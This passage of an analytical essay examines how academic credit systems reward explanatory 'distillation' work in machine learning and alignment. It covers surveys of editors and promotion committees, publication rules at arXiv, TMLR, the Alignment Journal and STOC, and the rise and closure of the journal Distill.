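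Earlier software suggests how the citation advantage of reviews may change as they become easier to produce. Programs that appeared around 2010 sped up systematic reviews and meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of several studies. According to Smyth and Cunningham, the yearly number of systematic reviews grew 40-fold between 2000 and 2024, while research papers grew 2.6-fold. Between 2000–2009 and 2015–2024, the median systematic review's citation score fell by 17% and the median meta-analysis's by 42%. Some of that fall may be because reviews gather citations slowly and the newer ones have had less time. But narrative reviews, which the programs did not help much with, gained 16% over the same period. AI models now help most with narrative reviews. Among the 2024 papers with the strongest signs of AI use, narrative reviews scored higher than any other type of paper. If the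 earlier pattern repeats, narrative reviews, the kind closest to distillation, will lose some of their citation advantage.

Elazar and Antoniak sorted computer science papers by the topic labels in OpenAlex, an online research catalogue, and found that "Safety Research" had the highest proportion of reviews, about 60%, compared with about 6% for machine learning. The label may cover AI ethics and policy as well as alignment, and position papers probably account for some of the 60%. Even so, it is hard to argue that the wider safety literature lacks papers that discuss other papers. Any shortage is more likely to be of good explanations of particular difficult ideas.

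AI-written surveys may also make it harder for a careful distiller to stand out. In the earlier hiring example, a decent summary was already weak evidence of ability. If AI lets every applicant produce one, the employer can't use it to judge ability at all. A distiller would then need to show something a generated survey lacks, such as a new example or a corrected error.

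## How hiring, promotion and grant committees judge explanatory work

A review's citations help its author's career only if the committees that decide on jobs, promotions and grants give them weight. Researchers have studied this by surveying journal editors and professors and by reading universities' written promotion rules. Most of their evidence comes from medicine and from universities in the US and Canada. Much alignment research happens at AI companies and non-profits, which don't offer tenure, so the evidence applies most directly to academics and to students who may want a university post later.

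### Systematic reviews as original research

Systematic reviews resemble research more than other kinds of explanation do, because they follow a stated method. If committees doubt that a systematic review counts as research, they are unlikely to count a blog post about one theorem.

*Scientific Value of Systematic Reviews* (Meerpohl, Herrle and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2009 email survey of the editors of the 118 journals that the US National Library of Medicine lists as core clinical journals. Editors of 65 journals (55%) replied. Of these, 57% said that systematic reviews are original research, 14% said so only under certain conditions, such as the inclusion of a meta-analysis, and 29% said that they are not. Only four editors said that their journals never published systematic reviews, so at least fourteen of the nineteen who denied that they are original research must have been publishing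 them anyway. One explained that a systematic review is rigorous scholarship but not the "scholarship of discovery".

Editors who did not reply may value reviews less than those who did. Meerpohl and colleagues found that 30 (57%) of the 53 journals whose editors did not reply had published at least one systematic review that year, whereas 94% of the editors who replied said that their journals published them.

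Krnic Martinic, Meerpohl and colleagues (2019), in *Attitudes of editors of core clinical journals*, repeated the survey in 2018, expecting opinion to have moved in favour of reviews. Seventy-three editors at 72 journals responded (62%), and 65 of them answered the question about originality. Of these, 80% accepted systematic reviews as original research, including those who set conditions, compared with 71% before. Because the sample was small, the true change could be anything from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 23. Two editors of the same journal gave opposite answers.

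Krnic Martinic and colleagues also interviewed fifteen of the editors, who disagreed about what "original" means. Some said it meant collecting one's own data, others said it meant reaching a new conclusion or following a method that others could repeat, and one said it meant only that the work had not been published before. One of the editors who insisted on a meta-analysis admitted that authors often cannot tell at the start whether the studies they find will be similar enough to combine, so they may set out to do original research and, through no fault of their own, produce something that does not count as original.

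An explanation of an alignment argument involves no patients and usually has no numbers to combine, so it would not qualify under any definition that requires data. It could qualify under one that requires a new way of looking at an old question, especially if Olah and Carter are right that a good explanation transforms the idea. A distiller's credit could therefore depend on which definition the evaluator uses.

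Some of the editors doubted authors' motives. One said that people write systematic reviews because they need to fill a CV and have no data of their own. Another, who did count reviews as original research, complained that journals receive too many because a researcher can produce one without leaving home. A third said that any editor who cares about the journal's impact factor, the average number of citations to its recent articles, will love to publish good ones. Editors therefore have their own reason to publish reviews, whether or not a promotion committee gives the author much credit.

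The interviews touched only briefly on careers. One editor said that the promotion committee at their own institution already gave syntheses strong weight. Six would accept a systematic review as a doctoral thesis, one would not, and one wanted either two reviews or a review and a primary study. The people who run doctoral programmes seem more doubtful. Krnic Martinic and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of those in charge of European biomedical programmes, in which almost half said that a systematic review could make up all or part of a thesis. But more than half agreed that such reviews "do not produce enough new knowledge for a dissertation", and most did not know the basic concepts of the method. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain some of the low standing of reviews, and better information could reduce it without any change in values.

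### Promotion files

North American universities usually judge their faculty on research, teaching and service. Service covers committee work and most activity aimed at people outside the university. In *How significant are the public dimensions of faculty work*, Alperin, Muñoz Nieves and colleagues (2019) gathered 864 documents on review, promotion and tenure from 129 universities in the US and Canada, chosen at random within each type of institution, and searched them for particular terms. Documents from more than 90% of institutions of each type mentioned traditional research outputs. "Service" was the most common word within fifteen words of "public". The most common word near "community" was "university", which Alperin and colleagues took as a sign that the community was mostly other academics.

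Counting words shows what the rules mention but not how committees apply them, and the team obtained department-level documents from only 60 of the universities. Distillation also differs from public outreach. A tutorial on Wentworth's abstraction results, for example, would be for other researchers, and a committee might count it as research, teaching or service.

Whether explanatory work counts as research, teaching or service makes a large difference to its author. *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes* (Schimanski and Alperin, 2018) reviews decades of surveys on how much weight each receives. Faculty at the University of Pittsburgh's School of Education estimated that their promotion decisions rested 66% on research, 26% on teaching and 9% on service. Heads of US geoscience departments put their own decisions at 37% research, 48% teaching and 14% service.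 If the heads are right, an author would do well to present an explanation as teaching, but faculty in most of the surveys believed that good teaching could not make up for a weak research record.

The surveys also cover textbooks. The geoscience heads rated publications on a scale from 1 (very important) to 5 (not considered). National and international journals scored 1.22 and book chapters about 2, while textbooks, laboratory manuals and field guides scored worse than 2.5. In economics, too, a textbook generally counts for less than a scholarly monograph. Blog posts count for even less. Candidates at research universities seldom include them in their applications, and evaluators may treat them as neutral or even hold them against the candidate.

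The geoscience survey is about two decades old, and department heads may describe their decisions as more generous than they are. But they ranked a book, which may take years to write and may teach thousands of students, well below a single journal article. This is close to the earlier worked example's assumption that an explanation earns a fifth of the credit of a new result.

Professors' beliefs about what evaluators value also matter, because they choose their work accordingly. Niles, Schimanski and colleagues (2020), in *Why we publish where we do*, surveyed faculty in the departments that Alperin and colleagues had studied, and 338 people (22%) at 55 institutions replied. Respondents thought evaluators gave most weight to a person's total number of publications (5.40 on a scale from 1 to 6), the number per year (5.29) and the name recognition of the journals (4.83). They rated blogs,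 preprints and free public access lowest. The twelve items they rated did not include review articles, tutorials or textbooks.

A committee that mainly counts publications gives a survey article in a journal as much credit as a paper reporting an experiment, unless it counts reviews separately. It gives a LessWrong post no credit, however many people the post helps. This would push academics who like explaining towards formal surveys, even when a short account of one difficult result would be more useful.

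Niles and colleagues also asked people what they cared about when choosing a journal and what they thought their peers cared about. Respondents rated reaching the right readers at 5.02 for themselves and 4.60 for their peers, but rated a journal's impact factor at 4.29 for themselves and 4.77 for their peers. Niles and colleagues suggest that academics may be following a norm that few of them hold. They add that the older and tenured faculty who usually sit on promotion committees care less about prestige than their junior colleagues fear, and think more highly of outputs such as blogs.

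If that is right, open discussion might do more for explainers than new rules would. But people tend to describe themselves as less vain than others, as Niles and colleagues acknowledge. Older respondents also rated blogs only slightly higher (a correlation of 0.16, so age accounts for less than 3% of the variation). In any case, junior academics have to act on what they can see. *Public engagement* reports focus groups with university faculty. One participant said, "I know what a publication does to my tenure file", but had no idea what public engagement did to it. Others called such work "icing on the cake". A cautious person will put off work with an unknown reward until after tenure, even if the reward would have been decent.

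### Original contributions and unusual ideas

Committees do not always reward novelty. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators systematically gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own areas of expertise.

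The result about expertise is the stronger of the two because random assignment kept evaluators from picking proposals they expected to like or dislike. Novelty can't be randomly assigned, so highly novel proposals may also have been vaguer or less likely to work, in which case their low scores were partly fair.

The apparent conflict with the usual complaint comes from two meanings of "new". Committees require an original contribution, meaning a result that nobody has reported. They do not necessarily want an unusual idea, and may penalise one. Measuring a well-known effect in one more material is an original contribution, but not an unusual idea. A distillation that makes a strange theory intelligible may be more inventive, but it reports no new result, so it does not meet the requirement. On this account, committees give the most credit to modest extensions of something they already accept,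 which puts both distillers and people with odd theories at a disadvantage.

The finding about expertise suggests a further difficulty for distillers, although the experiment included only research proposals. Experts are best able to judge whether an explanation is accurate and improves on earlier ones, but if they mark applications in their own field more harshly, they will judge distillers in that field most harshly. They also have little use for an explanation of what they already understand. A panel could partly correct for this by asking the expert whether a sample explanation is correct and asking someone from a neighbouring field whether they could follow it.

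### Fewer papers and more conversation

AI models can now prove research-level theorems and write them up, so mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists are arguing about what a publication list still shows. In *Only Anatevka* (2026), Sussman, a postdoctoral mathematician, argues that mathematicians say they value understanding but cannot reward it directly, so they reward published papers as a measurable substitute. He lists distillation, exposition, simplification, refereeing and teaching among the "second-class mathematical activities" that suffer as a result, and says mathematicians, not AI companies, are responsible for fixing this.

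In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student, describes using AI to solve a significant open problem in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. He then spent three weeks with his adviser reworking the proof until its key ideas were clear, and partway through began to worry that someone else would publish first. He argues that writing well slows a researcher down and is "minimally rewarded" compared with solving more problems, so researchers who care about clarity fall behind those who don't. He wants hiring committees to state in their job listings for the current hiring season which activities they value, without waiting for the whole profession to agree.

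In November 2026, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow endorsed a more specific proposal from a group of theory faculty. According to *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026), the group wants hiring committees to consider at most three works produced since July 2026, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. It also wants committees to test more thoroughly how well candidates understand those works, for example through a blackboard talk or a more mathematical interview. Fortnow complains that computer scientists too often count papers. As a department chair, he asked each applicant to upload a single paper, though he was not sure that his colleagues always read it.

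Some hiring committees and funders already limit how many works applicants can submit. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked applicants for three papers, although only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did so. The German and Dutch research funders DFG and NWO also judge applicants on a few attached publications. New York University's computer science department, on its *Job Openings* page, asks for three "publications, software, or research products". "Research products" might include a tutorial, but the applicant would have to risk one of the three places on it.

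A cap's effect on the value of explanation depends on who is explaining. Suppose a committee would value a candidate's four papers at 10, 8, 6 and 4 points. The candidate can write another paper worth 5, rewrite the 8-point paper clearly enough to make it worth 9, or distil someone else's work, which would be worth 3.

| Use of the candidate's time | Gain if everything counts | Gain if only the best three count |
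|---|---|---|
| Another paper worth 5 points | 5 | 0 |
| A clearer version of the 8-point paper | 1 | 1 |
| A distillation worth 3 points | 3 | 0 |

With no limit, the extra paper adds by far the most points. With a limit of three, only the clearer rewrite adds any. The limit encourages originators to explain their own results better but does not help the independent distiller, whose work never reaches the top three. For a newcomer with only two papers, though, a distillation would fill the empty place and earn its full 3 points. The limit also reduces what a candidate gives up by spending time on distillation, since a fifth paper would not have counted.

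Testing a candidate's understanding could help explainers more. In the earlier hiring example, where half the applicants were very able, a new result raised the employer's estimate that its author was one of them from 50% to 80%. If AI now allows 90% of the very able applicants and 80% of the others to produce a new result, the same evidence raises the estimate only to 53%. If 70% of the very able and 20% of the others can explain their work at a blackboard and answer hard questions about it, a successful talk alone raises the estimate from 50% to 78%. A committee that wants the ablest researcher would then have good reason to look for people who can explain, even if it had no interest in explanation for its own sake.

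Several mathematicians expect or want hiring to depend more on how well candidates understand and explain mathematics. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) predicts that mathematics departments will hire and promote people who understand a great deal of difficult mathematics and can communicate it, especially in speech, because good written arguments will no longer show that their author understands them. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring to rely more on talks and sustained discussion, and less on papers as decisive proof of ability. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), one mathematician hopes that the profession will reorganise itself around "collective understanding and human exposition", and another asks how a committee will recognise talent if AI can reproduce the candidate's papers.

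These are mostly proposals and predictions, and a preference for good talkers would not by itself reduce research debt. A blackboard talk in a job interview helps the few people in the room, and usually nobody writes it down. Hiring people for such talks rewards skill at explaining, but it doesn't reward producing explanations that other people can use. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), on the blog that Fortnow shares with Bill Gasarch, recommends that job seekers make a short video describing their research to computer scientists in general. Such a video would be public, but it would cover only the candidate's own work.

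In a summary of *Mathematics of the Future* for the blog Proofs and Prompts, Etingof and Gerovitch write that a doctoral thesis need not contain the first proof of anything, and that its originality can lie in connections or synthesis. They also see mathematicians as interpreters who help others absorb large quantities of AI-produced results. If departments adopted that standard for theses, a student could earn a doctorate for synthesis. In the 2017 survey, more than half of those running European biomedical programmes thought this kind of work did not contain enough new knowledge.

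## Publication rules for surveys, tutorials and position papers

A committee that counts publications can credit an explanation only if a venue has published it. The main outlets for machine-learning and alignment research accept surveys, but they have tightened their conditions since AI models became able to write them. Few accept plain explanations of someone else's result.

### arXiv's rule on reviews

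Most machine-learning researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free online repository, before or instead of publishing them formally. Volunteer moderators check that submissions are suitable, but nobody reviews them in depth. On 31 October 2025, in a notice titled *Attention Authors*, arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider a review article or position paper only with proof that a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted it. Ordinary research papers are exempt, including, as The Decoder, an AI news site, notes, papers on the social effects of technology.

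The reason was the number of review articles arXiv was receiving, which it put at hundreds a month in a statement quoted by the technology news site 404 Media. It blamed language models for making them easy to produce and described most of them as "little more than annotated bibliographies", which list papers without seriously discussing the open problems. Reviews and position papers had never been on arXiv's list of accepted types, but moderators had let some in at their discretion when the subject was of academic interest and the author was a known researcher.

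An invented example illustrates why moderators' discretion stopped working. Suppose they used to receive 20 review papers a month, 15 of them good, and now receive 300, 30 of them good. Accepting everything would once have let in 5 poor papers a month, and would now let in 270. Spending twenty minutes on each of the 300 would take volunteers 100 hours. Asking for proof of acceptance takes almost no time, but it holds back the 30 good papers until a journal or conference has accepted them.

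That delay probably hurts early-career authors most. A survey still under review is little help with a job application due next month. Unknown researchers also rely on arXiv's listings, while famous ones can put a survey on a personal website and expect people to find it. But the old practice openly favoured known researchers, whereas many journals hide authors' names from reviewers, so a newcomer with a careful survey and time to wait may be better off under the new rule.

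Stanford's library invites the university's authors to use the Stanford Digital Repository for the reviews and position papers that arXiv now turns away. Each paper gets a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes it easy to cite. Independent distillers have no university library, so they would have to use a general-purpose repository that fewer machine-learning researchers browse.

arXiv has said that its other sections may adopt the same practice if they see a similar rise in AI-written reviews. SocArXiv, a repository for the social sciences, drew the line differently. Its *AI policy* bars superficial syntheses and reviews "whether created by machines or not", but does not bar reviews as a type. This is fairer to good reviews, but a moderator has to read each one to apply it.

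arXiv's rule also leaves most AI-written papers alone, because they are research papers and not reviews. Reviews are the easier target, since a moderator can see from the abstract that a paper is a review but can't so quickly see that a new experiment is worthless. A dull experiment therefore still goes online after a light check, while an excellent survey has to wait for a journal.

The rule affects the safety literature more than machine learning generally because reviews and position papers make up a far larger share of safety papers, as Elazar and Antoniak found. Some of these would have passed peer review anyway. The rule doesn't affect LessWrong posts or web pages such as Arb Research's yearly review, but an alignment survey that stays off arXiv loses the easiest way to reach machine-learning researchers who don't read those sites.

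### Machine-learning journals and conferences

Authors can submit surveys to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a free, peer-reviewed online journal that takes submissions almost all year and publishes accepted surveys as full journal publications. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* invite surveys that draw new connections, highlight trends and suggest new problems.

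TMLR reviewers judge surveys, like other papers, on whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers may not reject a paper because its method isn't novel, and a reviewer who is unsure whether anyone would be interested should assume that somebody would. On these criteria alone, a good explanation of an existing theorem might pass. But in TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the editors ask for a milder form of novelty in surveys. They want survey authors to stress their own contribution, and ideally to report connections that nobody has pointed out before.

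The acceptance criteria give the example of a student's report on re-running a published paper's experiments. The student learns from the work, but reviewers could reject the report if it offers no insight that other researchers can use.

TMLR's editors can also award a Survey Certification, a public endorsement, to an accepted survey that is exceptionally thorough or insightful. They awarded 28 in 2024 and 14 in 2023, according to TMLR's 2024 annual report. In October 2025, TMLR joined a scheme that lets selected journal papers be presented at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three leading machine-learning conferences. A survey that met the scheme's eligibility rules would get an audience that journal papers rarely reach.

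Submitting to TMLR can partly replace posting to arXiv while an author waits for a decision. The journal aims to decide in about nine weeks, but allows longer for papers with more than 12 pages of main text, as many surveys have. Once an editor has assigned reviewers, anyone can read the manuscript on the reviewing site OpenReview, where it stays even if the journal rejects it. The public version is anonymous until acceptance, so a survey can help readers for months before its author gets credit for it.

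Since the rise of AI-written papers, clarity has become a condition of acceptance. TMLR's criteria now require a paper to communicate its findings clearly to a human audience, and a paper produced by current AI systems with little or no human involvement is unlikely to qualify. Reiter (2026), in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, argues that a journal should reject a paper without sending it to reviewers if an editor cannot understand it after 10 to 15 minutes.

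Such a requirement gives authors their own reason to write clearly, but it doesn't reduce the research debt in papers already published.

Conferences mostly handle work without new results through separate tracks. ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. These tracks suit papers that argue the field should change course, but not explanations that take no side. Tutorials are talks that the organisers select, and they usually leave slides and a recording but no paper to cite. ICLR's blog post track, which began in 2022, comes closer to distillation because it invited posts about existing papers. It is also the nearest thing these conferences have to the journal Distill.

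### A journal for alignment

The Alignment Journal opened to all submissions on 22 October 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *Our Approach and Related Projects*. Philanthropic donors fund it, and a board of researchers from universities, companies and non-profits makes its scholarly decisions. Its organisers had argued that existing venues serve alignment badly because traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature, machine-learning conferences overemphasise short-term capabilities, and forum posts rarely get expert review unless they are among the most popular.

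The Alignment Journal judges whether a paper is correct, insightful and valuable. It doesn't require strict novelty, and will accept "insightful translational and synthesis work" that meets all three criteria. To count as valuable, a paper should be the most useful thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. This standard suits distillation unusually well, because a clear account of a difficult theory could be the best thing for many researchers to read even though the original paper contains all the same results.

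The editors reject some work without review, including "surveys without deep synthesis" and essays on research agendas or positions that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They would probably reject a catalogue like Arb Research's, however many people used it to find their way around the field.

In autumn 2026, the Alignment Journal's website listed four papers under review, one of them a literature review. *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review* examines 23 proposals for keeping control of an AI far more capable than people, from shutdown buttons to AI debate, and focuses on their limitations. It makes an argument about the literature instead of just listing it, which is presumably what the editors mean by synthesis. The journal is too new for its acceptance rate to mean much.

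The journal requires every submission to be available on a standard preprint repository, but arXiv won't take a computer science review until a journal or conference has accepted it. The editors therefore exempt types of paper that the appropriate repository doesn't allow.

The Alignment Journal's policy on expanded conference papers, adopted from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, limits when researchers can publish a better explanation of their own earlier results. New theoretical results or significant new insights can justify a second publication, but extra background material or proofs omitted from the conference version cannot. An author who turns a dense eight-page paper into thirty readable pages may therefore get no second publication unless the rewriting also produces a new insight.

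The journal's most direct reward for explanation goes to reviewers. Each accepted paper appears with a short public summary by a reviewer, which the organisers first called a "reviewer abstract". It should tell readers what the paper contains, how it relates to earlier work, where it is weak and who would benefit from reading it. Reviewers can sign the summary to get credit for work that normally stays in a confidential report.

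The organisers tried this in 2025 at ODYSSEY, an alignment conference, where they offered one reviewer per accepted paper $100 to write the summary. They had worried about conflict between reviewers and authors but found very little. Their initial proposal for the journal offered more, with $300 for the summary and $100 plus $20 a page for a review, doubled for an excellent one, and a bonus for speed. On that scale, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $500 before any speed bonus, and a summary of one to three paragraphs would add 60%.

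This is a rare case of a venue paying for distillation by someone other than the originator. The summaries are brief, though, and cover only papers the journal publishes. Authors also have some control over the wording, since they may withdraw the paper if they can't agree on it with the reviewers and editors.

### What a written survey proves

Before language models, a convincing survey of a hundred papers was good evidence that its author had read them. Suppose 80% of people who set out to write such a survey read the papers, and 60% of those who read them wrote a convincing survey, compared with 5% of those who didn't. Then the author of a convincing survey was about 98% likely to have read the papers.

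If 80% of survey authors read the papers, and AI lets 90% of authors produce something convincing whether or not they did the reading, the chance that a convincing survey has a well-read author drops to 80%, the same as for any survey. Easier writing may also attract people who never intended to read the papers. If only 30% of survey authors now do the reading, an employer should give a convincing survey only a 30% chance of having a well-read author, so careful authors lose standing because of what other people submit.

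Peer review partly solves this problem. Reviewers can check whether a survey is accurate and whether the connections it draws are real, which is most of what a reader needs to know. But they judge the text, so if AI can write a survey good enough to pass, acceptance doesn't show that the author understands it. arXiv's rule therefore protects readers better than it protects survey writers' reputations.

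One response is to ask authors to disclose how they used AI. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned text written by language models in 2026 but has dropped the ban for 2027. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that authors may use AI to create content if they disclose it and take full responsibility for the work. Honest disclosure shows readers how a paper was written, but not whether its authors understand the subject.

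STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tests authors' understanding more directly. Its organisers say in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. They fear that speakers won't be able to answer basic questions about their talks. They also expected a sharp rise in submissions, because ICLR's had gone from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. For 2027, STOC therefore limits each author to five papers, publishes all submissions with their authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work.

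Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the authors' video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover why the problem matters, the ideas behind the proofs and the main technical difficulties. The speaker must be a listed author and visible on screen. AI may help with slides and editing but may not give the talk. Production quality doesn't count. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

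According to STOC's *Call for Papers*, the committee will give substantial weight to exposition. Authors must present their main ideas to a general audience of theorists within the first twelve pages, and the committee may reject a paper without full review if they do this badly.

These rules give explanation more weight than most venues do, but only when authors explain their own results. STOC still asks for "new and original research", so even an excellent account of somebody else's theorem isn't eligible. The video is also an imperfect test of understanding, because an author could rehearse an AI-written script and nobody can ask a recorded speaker the basic questions that the organisers worry about. A nervous speaker who understands the proof may also do worse than a confident one who doesn't.

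Submissions still rose under STOC's rules, though they might have risen more without them. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and STOC's public list has 1,665. If each came with a video of the required length, the videos contain between 550 and 830 hours of explanation. STOC will use them only for reviewing and won't make them public.

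## The journal Distill and why it stopped

Distill, the online journal that published *Research Debt*, ran from 2016 to 2021 and tried to give explanations the same standing as research papers. Its founders believed that explanations in machine learning earned little credit partly because no journal would publish them, and they expected authors to write more once a proper journal accepted them. Distill is therefore the closest thing to a test of the claim that explanations are scarce because they go unrecognised, which its editors no longer believed after four years.

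Chris Olah founded the journal with Shan Carter. The articles on his blog had more than two million views, and university courses used some of them. Yet Olah (2017) wrote in his launch post that his work often "felt illegitimate", because he was best at explaining other people's discoveries and his field prizes new research. Other explainers told him they felt the same pressure to work on something else.

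Carter and Olah (2017), which announced *Distill*'s launch on Google's research blog, argued that without a suitable venue, many significant contributions don't count as "real academic contributions" and their authors miss out on academic support. Distill's overview page describes a common workaround, the "proxy paper", in which authors write a conventional paper around unconventional work to get credit for it, which multiplies the effort. In Olah's view, most of the credit for a joint article on a blog goes to the blog's owner.

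### What Distill offered

Distill's articles were peer reviewed, received DOIs and appeared in Google Scholar, according to its guide for authors. The journal published new research and also had a category for exposition, which included reviews, tutorials and primers. Under its reviewer worksheet, a better explanation of a known idea counted as a research contribution. That is more generous than TMLR's current policy, which prefers surveys that report new connections.

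Many articles had interactive diagrams. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, for example, explains a method for drawing complicated data as a flat map, and lets readers change the settings and watch the map change. Another article, by Gabriel Goh, explains momentum, a technique that speeds up model training by carrying over part of each step into the next. While building the diagrams, Goh found gaps in his understanding of how momentum changes the mathematics of training, which supports Olah and Carter's view that a good explanation can transform an idea. In 2019, Distill also published one of the better-known papers about alignment, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell.

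The editors gave away the template behind these articles so that anyone could publish in the same style. But in Distill itself they avoided articles that looked like an "accompanying blog post" for an existing paper, because they wanted institutions to treat the journal as a primary publication. A researcher who wanted credit from both a conference and Distill had to write something substantially different for each.

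By August 2018, the journal had published only 12 papers, but they had more than a million readers and averaged 23 citations each, according to an editorial update (Distill 2018). That average put it in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. The editors called the comparison somewhat unfair, since a small journal can more easily publish only influential papers. The average also includes papers with new results, so it doesn't show how many citations a purely explanatory paper would typically get.

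### The prize

Distill's founders also set up a prize for clear explanations of machine learning. The prize page promised annual awards of about $10,000 each from 2018, paid out of an initial fund of $125,000. Olah contributed $25,000 of this. The other donors were Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, the AI company DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. OpenAI's *Distill* noted that the work could have appeared in any venue.

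Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 to the Distill Prize and agreed to administer it. It hoped to meet researchers who could write clearly about how machine-learning systems work and might be open to writing about the risks of advanced AI. In *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, Open Philanthropy estimated only a 10% chance that the prize would never go ahead without its money.

The organisers struggled to judge the prize. It attracted 59 submissions, including several lecture series that lasted many hours, which they had not expected and had no good way to assess. They had planned to choose winners by the end of February 2018. In August they admitted that they had not done so, partly blamed their own perfectionism, and set a new target of Thanksgiving. The prize page lists no winners, and it is unclear whether anyone received the money.

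A prize that nobody awards gives writers very little incentive, so this part of the experiment is almost no evidence about whether money produces better explanations. It does show that judging explanations takes a lot of time. Even at two hours per entry, one judge would have needed about three weeks of full-time work to judge 59 entries.

### The work behind each article

Distill told authors to expect to spend more than 100 hours on an article. Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, reported that writing and review each took about twice as long as for a conference paper. He reread a textbook, watched lectures, and restarted his draft from scratch a couple of times. He enjoyed the result, learned a great deal from the editors, and recommended the experience.

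Teaching authors was the journal's largest hidden burden. Few researchers had the design skills for a Distill article, so the editors helped them with diagrams, writing and structure. In 2018, the editors estimated that this took up to 20–80 hours per article. They were all volunteers with other jobs. They dropped the formal mentoring policy that year because they could not keep up, but every article still needed significant work from them.

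Mentoring also conflicted with the editors' duty to judge articles. An editor who had spent weeks helping an author then had to decide whether to reject the article, which was hard on both of them. The help often came too late, because the author had already settled the article's basic structure. Sometimes an editor contributed so much that the author offered to make them a co-author. Co-authorship would have been fair credit for the work, but the editor could not then have judged the article independently.

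Outsiders were already suspicious of how many articles the editors wrote. *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), a post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, counted 26 author credits in Distill's first ten articles. Google employees held 21 of these, and people who had been Distill editors held 12. The post's author, the publishing executive Kent Anderson, found it tempting to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal". The education writer Stephen Downes replied on his own site that Distill did not need to become more like other journals because readers already took it seriously, and noted that the blog tends to speak for publishers.

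The editors had a reasonable defence, since few people wanted to write such articles and the journal had recruited some of its editors from among its authors. ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* lists five papers, three of them by Olah or Carter with various co-authors. Its *Distill 2019* lists eight, at least two of which Olah co-wrote, so the journal may have been slowly relying less on its editors' own work. But the criticism led the editors to hold back several of their own articles that they thought readers would have valued.

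### What the editors concluded

On 2 July 2021, the editors announced a one-year hiatus and warned that it might become permanent. In their closing essay, Distill (2021), they gave two reasons for rejecting the theory behind the journal. First, publication in a journal like Distill did not much change how seriously most institutions took unconventional work. More liberal institutions respected good articles wherever they appeared, and more conservative ones remained unmoved. Second, the main bottleneck was the effort each article took and the unusual combination of scientific and design skills it required, rather than the lack of a venue.

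Olah's career illustrates how rare that combination is. In a 2021 interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he said that he had been neither an exceptional artist nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but that for a while he was plausibly the best person in the world at the two together. He added that society trains people for established sets of skills but seldom for unusual mixtures.

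The editors attributed their burnout to conflicting goals and impossible standards. They had each often spent 50 hours or more on some early articles, about as long as it would have taken to write a short article of their own, and still felt they were falling short. By 2021 their reviews had become slow and much like those of any other journal. They worried that running Distill half-heartedly would waste authors' time and discourage others from starting something better. They considered handing the journal over, but wanted to preserve its peculiar character.

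### How much this tells us about credit

The editors were well placed to see what went wrong, but they were also exhausted volunteers explaining why they had stopped. They gave no survey of hiring committees and no examples of people whose promotion had or hadn't benefited from a Distill article, so their statement about liberal and conservative institutions is an informed impression. It fits the surveys of North American professors, who thought evaluators gave little weight to anything outside familiar journals.

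Distill's authors were also unrepresentative. Most of the early ones worked at Google, where nobody needs tenure and a good blog post could already help a career, as Olah's had, so the journal could add little to the credit they already received. It was meant to help academics whose committees count formal publications, but few of them took part at first. Five years was also a short time to test the journal's effect on academic careers, since a doctoral student who published in Distill in 2017 would probably not have come up for tenure until after it closed.

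Even full recognition might not have been enough. Suppose a conference paper takes 100 hours and a Distill article takes 200, as Greydanus's estimate implies, and a hiring committee values them equally. The Distill author still gets half as much credit per hour, so the committee would have to value the article twice as highly as the paper to make the two equally attractive. The editors blamed the effort involved, but that is partly a problem of reward, since people will take on laborious work if they are rewarded well enough.

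Distill never tried paying people for their work, most clearly its editors, although *Research Debt* had called for reliable jobs as well as a journal and a prize. At an assumed $100 an hour, the $125,000 in the prize fund would have paid for 1,250 hours of editing, or 50 hours for each of 25 articles. That is twice as many articles as the journal had published by August 2018. Paid editors might still have struggled to both mentor authors and reject their papers, but they would not have had to do it on top of another job.

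One observation in the closing essay suggests that recognition does matter. Distill sometimes published a debate about a paper and named the commentators as authors, as it did in 2019 for a disputed paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. The editors found that reviewers put "orders of magnitude more energy" into these discussions than into routine reviews, because they felt that the work mattered and that others would see it as a scientific contribution. The reviewers may simply have found the disputed papers more interesting. Still, reviewing, like distillation, helps people understand existing research, and here scientists put much more effort into it when they were named as authors.

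Distill offered a respectable venue without salaries or training, and it does not seem to have brought out many more explanations. This is evidence against the simplest remedy for the shortage, a new journal. It is much weaker evidence about what steady jobs would do, and it can't show whether the shortage came from a lack of skill or a lack of reward, because authors had to overcome both.

### After Distill

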